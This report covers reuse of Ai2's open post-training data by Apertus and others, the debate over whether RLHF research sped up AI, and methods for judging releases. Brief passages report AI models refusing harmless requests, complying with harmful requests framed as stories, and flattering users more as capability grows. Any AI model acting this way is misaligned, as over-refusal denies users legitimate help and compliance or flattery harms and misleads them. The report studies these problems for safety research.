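The best-documented outside reuse is in Apertus, a family of fully open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from the Swiss AI Initiative. The team used Ai2's data differently in the first version, released in September 2025, and in Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026.

For the first version, the team tried the Tülu 3 mixture with and without material whose licences it considered too restrictive. *Apertus* (2025) reports that removing test questions made almost no difference to the average score, but removing the restricted material lowered it from 44.3% to 41.7%. The largest loss was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where one score fell from 51.3% to 25.3%. Some other scores rose slightly. The team accepted the loss to comply with the licences. A developer with stricter legal rules than Ai2's may therefore be unable to reproduce Ai2's results,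 even when all the data is available.

The final SFT mixture had about 4.2 million examples, of which roughly 14% carry an Ai2 label. Most of these are listed under OLMo 2, for which Ai2 had adapted the Tülu 3 data, so searching the table only for "Tülu" would miss them. Conversely, Tülu 3 includes existing datasets such as SciRIFF, so finding SciRIFF in another developer's table doesn't show that it came through Tülu.

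Asking the finished model where its training data came from wouldn't help either. The Apertus team searched the data for names such as "Allen Institute", "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" and removed them so that the model wouldn't misidentify its developer.

Little of Ai2's SFT data remained by Apertus 1.5. Of the 3.7 million text examples listed in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), only one set of 7,028 conversations still has a Tülu label. The team also used prompts from the Olmo 3 data to build new instruction-following examples, but had other models write the answers.

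The team treated preference data similarly. For the first version, it took 380,537 prompts from the OLMo 2 preference mixture, collected new answers from Llama, Qwen and Apertus models, and had a separate reward model score them. For Apertus 1.5, it used the prompts from Dolci, Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3, and discarded Ai2's answers and labels. It made a fixed set of 245,898 pairs by collecting answers from 24 models and having a large Qwen model score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.

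Those are the four qualities in UltraFeedback, and the first Apertus team borrowed UltraFeedback's instructions for getting truthful, helpful or honest answers from a model. UltraFeedback's method has therefore spread further here than its data. HH-RLHF is not in either Apertus SFT list or any of the three Puro-2B sets. Its documented reuse is mainly in guard models, including ShieldGemma and ExpGuard.

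### What happens to the safety examples

The table shows what each team did with the safety data in Ai2's mixtures.

| Training set | Safety data from Ai2's mixtures | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, broad mixture | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot | Took a smaller selection |
| Puro-2B, two sets for mathematics and code | None | Left safety out |
| Apertus, SFT | 10,793 CoCoNot examples | Left out WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, added safety data from NVIDIA |
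| Apertus 1.5, SFT | None listed | Used 13,765 NVIDIA safety examples with new answers |
| Apertus 1.5, preference data | All three, about 10.7% of the pairs | Kept the prompts, replaced every answer and label |

The first Apertus mixture kept nearly all of CoCoNot, the smallest of Ai2's three safety datasets, but not the two that cover harmful requests and jailbreaks. Licences may be one reason. The team added NVIDIA's safety data instead and no longer relied on Ai2's examples of how to refuse.

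The Apertus team also had problems with NVIDIA's examples. Some answers refused harmless requests, and a few helped with dangerous ones. For Apertus 1.5, the team replaced them using another developer's open release, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, to write new answers and a Qwen model to check them. This is an unusual use of a guard model.

Asking only whether a developer kept or dropped a preference dataset can miss cases where the developer kept part of it. Apertus 1.5 was still trained on the harmful requests that Ai2 had collected, but a Qwen model decided which answers were better. Harmlessness wasn't one of the four qualities it scored, and the later stage of preference training used only helpfulness. Lambert and colleagues had also left harmlessness out of Tülu 3's scoring, and those models' safety scores fell. In Apertus 1.5, preference training raised the average safety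 score by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger. The two projects used different base models, judges and tests, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause, but the Apertus results show that replacing the labels doesn't have to make a model less safe.

Other researchers have reused the safety portion on its own. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds multilingual safety training data and tests it on models including the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. The researchers noticed that short requests beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain" were almost all paired with refusals, which could teach a model to refuse anything phrased that way. They therefore used a Gemma model to rewrite short WildGuardMix prompts as harmless requests with the same form. Teams that add safety data to their own mixtures should check for the same imbalance.

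### Repeating the whole pipeline

Ai2 has reused its Tülu 3 pipeline on its OLMo 2 base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, starting with an SFT mixture of 939,104 prompts. For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models, Ai2 then removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff, because they seemed to make the models invent cutoff dates, which left 866,138 prompts. This is good evidence that the recipe works on another base model, but not that other developers have adopted it.

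Clear examples of outside developers following a whole published recipe are hard to find. Apertus comes closest, and its team borrowed several techniques from Ai2, including Tülu 3's length correction for DPO. But Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before preference training, uses mostly different data and adds a final stage based on a charter of Swiss values. Borrowing individual techniques may be the more natural way to use a published recipe, because a developer with a different base model, languages and legal obligations has little reason to copy every step.

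### Tracing a safety problem to individual examples

Open data can also help people who never train a model for release. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, investigated Olmo's preference training. The training improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

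Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in Dolci that train a model to comply with harmful requests, because the preferred answer encourages compliance and the rejected answer discourages it. Goodfire then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem while keeping the other gains.

The company had developed a method for predicting, before a full training run, what preference data will teach a model. The method also revealed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody would have thought to test for. A more harmful change could go unnoticed if developers test only for the problems they expect.

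Someone with only the final weights could have found that Olmo complied too often, but not which training examples caused it. To identify them, Goodfire needed the preference pairs, the model from before and after preference training, and the settings for repeating the run. Ai2 has an interest in promoting this case, and its own results for the 32-billion-parameter Think model show average safety rising slightly after DPO, so the problem may depend on the model or the kind of request. But other researchers can check Goodfire's findings against the same public data, which they could not do for a closed model.

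The Apertus team reused Dolci's prompts but replaced its labels, so Apertus 1.5 did not inherit the pairs that Goodfire found. The team's own judge could still have made similar mistakes.

### Most new models build on undisclosed post-training

Few of the models that people adapt can be examined like this. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. *Apertus* classes Qwen, Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss as open-weight but not fully open, and lists SmolLM3 and Marin as fully open. Anyone can search the training data of the fully open models for Tülu or WildGuardMix. For the others, finding no mention of a dataset doesn't show that the developers didn't use it. Qwen's developers, for example, could have used some or all of UltraFeedback without saying so.

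An outline of the training steps also isn't enough to show whether a developer used open data. Researchers know the main stages DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, for example, but a list of stages doesn't identify the training examples used in each.

NVIDIA has published a post-training mixture of more than 40 million examples, which *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* calls the largest open one. Apertus takes mathematics, code and safety data from it. NVIDIA therefore competes with Ai2 as a supplier of data to developers. Four of the six researchers behind *Fixing It in Post* work at IBM, which makes the Granite models, but this doesn't show that IBM trained Granite on TuluTalk.

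The 69% figure somewhat overstates the reach of Qwen's safety training. Qwen publishes base models as well as finished assistants, and a developer who starts from a base model doesn't inherit the assistant's post-training. Heavy fine-tuning can also change what an assistant has learned. Even so, Qwen's undisclosed post-training almost certainly reaches more models than any fully open recipe does.

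Qwen models also helped produce the preference data for some fully open models. They scored the data for Apertus 1.5 and wrote many of the answers in the data for Olmo 3. Researchers can read all of those scores and answers, but they can't find out what Qwen's developers did to produce the tendencies behind them.

Downloads suggest a similar gap in popularity. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that people had downloaded its models and datasets more than 50 million times from Hugging Face since spring 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b alone passed that total in less than ten months. The comparison is rough, because one research group may learn a lot from a single download of Dolci, but it suggests how small the audience for fully open work is.

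### The rising cost of a complete recipe

Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 paper, argued in a November 2026 talk at Cornell University that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). He compared this with the state of pretraining in early 2023, and thought the problem could be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

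This is partly because the recipes have changed. Tülu 3 trained one model through three stages. By 2026, some developers were training several specialist models, each for a field such as mathematics or coding, and then training a single model to learn from all of them. Each specialist may need its own data, tests and reinforcement learning.

The tasks have become longer too. Lambert cites Microsoft's figures for a day of reinforcement learning, when the median attempt at an instruction-following task took 2 minutes and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A program can still check the final result cheaply, but the developer pays for everything the model does before then. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

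Ai2's own costs also support this. Just extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter Think model cost about 130 times as much as all the final training runs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model a year earlier. The Olmo model is four times the size, which explains only a small part of the difference.

Developers can face limits other than money. The Apertus team had access to a large computing cluster but left tool-use tasks out of its reinforcement learning because the servers running the tools couldn't keep up. It also stopped training the smaller model while some of that model's scores were still rising.

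Lambert's argument applies to complete recipes at the frontier, but individual stages can still be cheap. The main preference training for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took less than 12 hours on 24 machines. At four GPUs per machine and $2 per GPU-hour, that cost less than $2,400. A university group can afford to test a new way to build safety pairs, but it would struggle to find out whether the result holds in a model that spends hours working with tools, where many of the newer risks arise.

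Better methods can remove some costs. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes up its findings. Training such an agent on the live web can take about 10 million searches. Ai2 instead collected the pages in advance and had the agent search the stored copy, which cut search fees in its experiments from $4,548 to $17.52. The average time each attempt spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to less than one. The saving excludes the cost of the processors used for training, and the method helps only with tasks whose environment developers can copy.

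### Who will maintain the recipes

A recipe also needs people to maintain it, because training libraries and licences change and new base models need new settings. Lambert now runs a different organisation, Trillium Labs, and Ai2's August announcement quoted Peter Clark as interim chief executive. These staff changes don't stop anyone from using what Ai2 has already published, but they make it less certain who will fix the older recipes or write the next large one.

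The evidence on whether Ai2 maintains its post-training software is mixed. *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the software's main page, promises continued updates. But in March 2026 the page's latest news item was the release of Olmo 3 four months earlier, and Ai2 described the built-in tests as unmaintained and directed users to its separate evaluation tool. Developers can update code without announcing it, so the lack of recent news is only weak evidence of neglect. A team that follows the original Tülu 3 instructions should still expect to replace some parts.

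The data itself looks more likely to remain available. Under the August agreement, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifted its usual limits on download speed. This helps researchers who need old releases to reproduce a result, but it doesn't keep those releases up to date.

Ai2 is still publishing. On 30 November 2026, it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Olmicro includes copies saved throughout training, so researchers can study how abilities develop as models grow. The second release was DR Tulu 2, and Ai2 described the other two as a web-navigation agent and a multimodal model. The four releases are useful for research, but none succeeds Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 as a complete recipe for a large general assistant.

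A team that depends on one of those recipes should therefore save its own copy of the data and code and record the exact version of every model it uses. It should also keep the scripts that prepare the data. Midway through the project, the Apertus team lost part of its processed training data when its computing cluster automatically deleted old files. It could recover the data only because it had the script for every dataset.

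## The dispute over whether publishing RLHF sped up AI

Few outside developers have followed a published recipe from start to finish, but RLHF spread through the whole industry. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay critical of the state of alignment research, noted that all the leading labs used RLHF or a variant to align models such as ChatGPT. The people who developed RLHF wanted to make advanced AI safer, but some of their colleagues now think they helped start the commercial race they feared.

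### From toy environments to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano writes that when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he wanted to find ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Such methods need a model to learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought impractical. RLHF was the simplest version to try.

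In the 2017 project, an agent learned simple tasks in games and simulations from people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and a follow-up paper on summarising text brought the method close to production quality.

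Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In January 2022 the company announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with SFT and then RLHF. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An outside researcher wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested.

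OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, describes it in *What just happened?* (2026) as a combination of InstructGPT's techniques and much of the code for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Would others have developed it anyway?

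Christiano published his defence of the RLHF work on the forum LessWrong that same month. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments.

Christiano thought RLHF was certain to arrive because the commercial reasons for it would grow as models improved. In his view, OpenAI's early work produced the method sooner, when it mattered little commercially, and gave researchers a head start on harder problems. He believed John Schulman's team, which he credited with building ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him.

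Habryka answered that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. (The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.) He didn't accept Schulman as an independent example either. Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka thought he might have avoided the work if colleagues had warned him about its commercial effects. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

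DeepMind had also used RLHF to build a chatbot, Sparrow, but Irving led that project after moving from OpenAI. Ngo concludes that safety-minded researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems of 2022, and that they justified their work by arguing that someone else would do it anyway.

This weakens the evidence that RLHF was inevitable, but doesn't show that it would have taken much longer without them. Other researchers had little reason to invent a method OpenAI was already publishing, so nobody can tell from their inactivity what they would have done otherwise.

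If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, OpenAI's early work did less good as well as less harm, because it gave alignment researchers only a short head start. Christiano accepts that the work mainly affected timing, so his defence depends on the head start having done more good than the earlier commercial use did harm.

### How much RLHF added to imitation

Christiano also argued that imitation learning, which includes SFT, works nearly as well as RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

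Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning, including on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and the older one had already learned from human ratings.

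Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano. OpenAI's headline comparison was between a small model trained with SFT and RLHF and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before any fine-tuning on OpenAI's human data, so it measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Ngo describes the larger model as having already been through SFT, which would make the result a direct comparison of RLHF with imitation. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, told Ngo that the small model had probably overfitted to the labellers, since OpenAI trained it on their preferences. Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce the small model's apparent advantage, but he still thinks Christiano should have discussed the result.

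Habryka's better argument was that RLHF helped developers prevent bad answers, whatever it did for average ones, because it gave them finer control over what a chatbot would say. He thought lack of control had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile replies made news in February 2023 and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. If he was right, Microsoft had relied on imitation and ended up with a product it could hardly sell.

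The Bing example is weaker than it looks. The claim about its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. It also searched the web, so users could influence it by publishing text for it to find, which wasn't possible with ChatGPT at the time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was initially sceptical of RLHF but later said that a real chatbot needed it. He was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", pretrained models without any fine-tuning for chat, so his remark doesn't show how well SFT alone would have worked. Ai2's later Tülu 3 results separate the stages and show that preference training clearly improved on SFT. But Ai2 used DPO rather than reinforcement learning for that stage, and its tests don't measure whether millions of people would enjoy using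 the model.

### A small share of the effort, and what it taught

Christiano argued that safety researchers should account for only a small part of AI progress, because they were a small fraction of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up. He made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days.

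Headcount is a poor guide to the effect of any one method, because a few people can solve a problem that is holding up an entire industry. Habryka thought RLHF had done this by removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn the argument from headcount, but he found a different criticism more persuasive, that safety-minded people had helped to train the language models themselves.

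His positive case was that alignment researchers need practical experience. Until someone builds the basic method, researchers can't check which of its predicted failures are real, and they struggle to interest others in fixing them. More ambitious proposals such as debate also use many of the same components. If alignment researchers avoided all work that made AI more useful, they might have to avoid engineering altogether.

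Some of the best evidence against this comes from Christiano himself. In the comments, he said that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected them to give interesting results on a much smaller model, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. So researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

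Ngo goes further, arguing that the promised successors to RLHF mostly never arrived. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge, replied with a defense of building RLHF first. He argued that if debate seemed to work and nobody had already tried RLHF, researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the debate or just from the human labels. This is a good reason to build RLHF before debate, but not a reason to build it in 2017 or to put it in a product.

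### Ten billion dollars, converted into weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

He reached the $10 billion through a series of guesses:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google.
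2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on how well products do.
4. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so it could plausibly account for $10 billion, or 8% to 20% of the product-related part.

Another commenter thought the total was much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. He argued that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 extra workers and their equipment, which is a lot to hire in a year. The $10 billion would be 20% of his total, instead of 2% to 5% of Habryka's, although a smaller total also makes the $10 billion itself less likely.

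Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. He argued that if every important event in AI had an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in investment they were supposed to explain. But he later noted that a hundred independent influences that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would usually shift the total by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion, because many cancel out.

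Credit is also hard to divide when an outcome needed more than one cause. If a company wouldn't exist without either of its two founders, crediting each founder with the whole company adds up to 200%. ChatGPT needed both a strong pretrained model and some way of turning it into an assistant. If no substitute for RLHF was available, someone could therefore credit RLHF with all of ChatGPT's effect and credit the pretrained model with all of it too.

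Once Habryka had explained how broadly he was counting, he and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2% to 5%. He thought this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

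Habryka put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, so that, per dollar, it would speed up AGI three to five times as much as typical AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the competition between companies far more than this.

A simple formula shows how much these assumptions matter:

`weeks due to RLHF = weeks due to ChatGPT × multiplier × share credited to RLHF`

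The table starts from Christiano's one to four weeks for ChatGPT.

| Multiplier for where the money went | All credited to RLHF | Half credited to RLHF | A tenth credited to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 weeks | 0.5–2 weeks | 1–3 days |
| 3 | 3–12 weeks | 1.5–6 weeks | 2–8 days |
| 5 | 5–20 weeks | 2.5–10 weeks | 4–14 days |

The largest figure is about 200 times the smallest. Most of that range comes from the multiplier and the share, which nobody has measured. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks may already account for where the money went. If so, the lower two rows count it twice. Habryka's own assumptions give 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF, half of his 8 to 16.

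Anthropic reportedly had a usable version of its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT came out but chose not to release it. If some company would have launched a similar chatbot three months after ChatGPT, OpenAI's release brought the AI boom forward by three months at most. The invention of RLHF could have sped up AI by more than that, because the rival chatbots used RLHF too.

Estimating the speedup in weeks also leaves out much of what worried Habryka. He feared that a race between Google and Microsoft would bring in less careful developers and make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, so the race could make regulation either easier or harder.

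### Inventing, publishing and shipping

People in this debate often use "RLHF research" to cover the invention of the method, the papers about it and the product that made it famous. The three had different effects, and claims about each need different evidence.

| Act | In the case of RLHF | Evidence that would show how much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | OpenAI's work from 2017 onwards | Records of similar projects by people with no link to OpenAI, and how far they had got |
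| Publishing | The papers up to InstructGPT, and Anthropic's paper and data in 2022 | Rivals' code, design documents and engineers' accounts showing what they took from the papers and how much time it saved |
| Shipping | ChatGPT in November 2022 | Companies' budgets and plans just before and after the launch, and tests of the same chatbot with and without RLHF |

Habryka's $10 billion estimate is for the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced InstructGPT ten months before ChatGPT without causing a comparable boom. In April 2022, Anthropic published a paper on its RLHF assistant and some of the data but kept the chatbot private. OpenAI could also have launched ChatGPT without publishing a paper on RLHF. So a team deciding whether to publish a training method should not treat the $10 billion as the likely cost.

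The harm from publishing depends on how much sooner the papers let other developers use RLHF. The papers may not have mattered much to OpenAI's two closest rivals, because people brought the knowledge with them from OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Irving had run OpenAI's language-model RLHF team before joining DeepMind. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which recounts that Irving couldn't tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models but still convinced them they had to catch up.

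The papers were probably more useful to developers who couldn't hire from the small group of people who already knew RLHF. Meta, for instance, described its use of RLHF in *Llama 2* in July 2023. By then ChatGPT had given developers a strong reason to learn the method, so even this case doesn't separate the effect of publishing the papers from the effect of releasing ChatGPT.

Chain-of-thought prompting offers a little evidence about what happens when researchers keep an idea quiet. The technique, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, improves results on many problems. Ngo says a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widespread and, as he understands it, held back for fear of speeding up AI. A commenter on his essay had also urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the technique, but now isn't sure that this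 made any difference or that they would do it again.

Withholding an idea probably gains little time when it is simple enough for anyone to come up with. But RLHF requires paid labellers and a reward model, and its training runs are unstable, so a rival starting without the papers might have needed much longer to get it working.

### The argument since 2023

Christiano conceded more later that year in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said that alignment is part of what makes AI usable and therefore contributes to AI's other harms, such as helping an authoritarian government rule with the cooperation of fewer people. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it also led governments to start preparing.

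He still defended alignment research overall, because he expected it to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He added that alignment research could do more harm than good only if faster progress cut into time that people were also using for things other than alignment, such as writing laws.

That argument treats all alignment research as interchangeable. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that companies will fix obvious problems anyway, because customers notice them. Fixing those problems early lets companies move faster, which leaves fewer years to work on problems that are harder to see and that nobody has a commercial reason to solve. RLHF could therefore have advanced one part of alignment while setting back another.

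Christiano's other argument for going ahead is that holding back a useful method creates what researchers call an overhang, unused potential that speeds up progress once developers finally use the method. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that faster progress later would cancel half, or perhaps two-thirds, of a one-year slowdown in 2023, leaving a real delay of four to six months. He valued extra time close to dangerous AI more than extra time in 2023, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and governments would take the problem more seriously.

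Ngo objects that people can use the overhang argument to justify speeding up almost anything, as long as they assume that something else will slow progress later. They usually assumed it would be the supply of computer chips, but investment has since grown enormously. He notes that AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One commenter replied that the argument predicts slower progress at each level of capability, not a later arrival date, so fast growth alone doesn't refute it. Testing it would require knowing how quickly AI would have advanced from the same level if ChatGPT had come later.

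Nielsen (2025) argues more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He also argues that the main danger is the power superintelligent AI would give people, whether or not it escapes their control. If he is right, better methods for making AI do what its users want could increase the danger even when they work perfectly.

In his reply to Ngo, Marks argued that alignment research will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. RLHF's commercial value is therefore not enough to condemn it, and he wanted a more careful account of the benefits. Marks works for a company that profits from this research, but his point is sound. Ngo answered that such an account would require guessing how history would otherwise have gone, which nobody can do reliably. He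 isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that researchers chose whichever guesses justified the work they already wanted to do.

A commenter mentioned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had liked the follow-up paper on summarising text. Another explained that Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had predicted the method would break down if pushed too far, and had measured when it did. Ngo said Yudkowsky's approval moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet at the time.

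Ngo suggests that researchers should state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when one turns out to be wrong. For RLHF, one such belief was that debate and similar methods would soon work on small models. If Christiano's team had written that down in 2017 with a date and a model size, they would have had a clear occasion to reconsider when the prediction failed, before ChatGPT was released.

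## Judging a planned release part by part

It rarely makes sense to judge a release as a whole, because its parts can do different things. Tülu 3, for example, contains both demonstrations of how to refuse dangerous requests and a method for making models better at mathematics. A team that has not yet published can measure what each part does and still keep some parts back. That puts it in a better position than the people who argued about RLHF after it had spread, when nobody could find out how AI would have developed without it.

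### Four steps

1. List everything that another developer could use by itself. This includes weights, prompts, answers, labels, code, settings and tests. It also includes the written description of the method, since a skilled team can often rebuild a method from a few pages.
2. Estimate how much each part improves safety, and how much it improves general ability or usefulness. The most direct way is to train the same model with and without the part and run both kinds of test each time.
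3. Find out what other developers already have. If they have an equivalent, publishing another changes little, for good or ill. If they don't, estimate how long they would need to develop one.
4. Choose how openly to release each part, and write down the reasons.

The third step is easy to skip, but it can reverse the decision. Releasing a part that greatly improves ability may do no harm if every competitor already has it. A small improvement may matter a lot if it removes the last obstacle to selling a product.

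### Reporting safety and ability together

For the second step, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers always report how a method affects both safety and general ability. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. They reason that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, because a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage in the wrong hands. So a method that raises both a safety score and general ability may not reduce the total risk. They call the added ability a "capabilities externality", another name for capability spillover.

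Suppose a team wants an image classifier to detect pictures unlike anything in its training data. The team could add a technique that does only this, or train a generally better classifier that also detects more of these pictures. Both would raise the safety score, but only the added technique would make the classifier safer than ordinary progress would have. To tell the two apart, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how their method affects both the safety goal and a standard test of ability. They want the balance between the two to shift towards safety, and suggest that more cautious researchers aim to leave ability roughly unchanged.

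The X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire of 15 questions, and no single answer is decisive. One question asks authors to name a way their own work could speed up general capabilities. Others ask whether the work helps with goals such as reasoning, planning or following clear instructions, and whether it improves safety only by improving capabilities.

One of their completed sheets covers adversarial training, which trains image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures so they are harder to fool. It has little direct spillover because it makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. They also note that these drawbacks are why most image classifiers in real use don't have it. Companies often adopt a safety method because it makes their product more useful, so a team that insists on no spillover may publish something that nobody uses.

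Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, but a literal ratio is hard to use. Adding safety data to Tülu 3's SFT mixture raised the safety score by 18.4 points and the general average by 0.6, a ratio of about 31. But the general average varied by 0.3 points when only the random seed changed. If the real gain was 0.3 points, the ratio would be 61, and if it was 0.9, the ratio would be 20. Reporting both changes with their margins of error is more informative than reporting the ratio.

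### A capability score from many tests

The team also needs safety tests that measure something other than ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how many existing tests do. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the authors, and the title is their word for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on tests of general ability. For chat models, they used 26 models and 12 tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
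2. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise, tests with widely varying scores would count for more.
3. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, using a technique called principal component analysis. A model's sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, then measure how closely the two rankings match.

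This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant scored 4.58, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen assistant scored −7.56.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is:

`ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))`

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models have ranks that differ by 1, and the fifth has the same rank on both, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. ρ ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

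Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation is near that level is hard to distinguish from another ability test. The table shows some of their results for chat models, where a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
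|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
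| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated strongly with ability. The WMDP result follows almost directly from the scoring, since a model loses points for knowing more biology. The sycophancy result is more surprising because it means the more capable models flattered users more.

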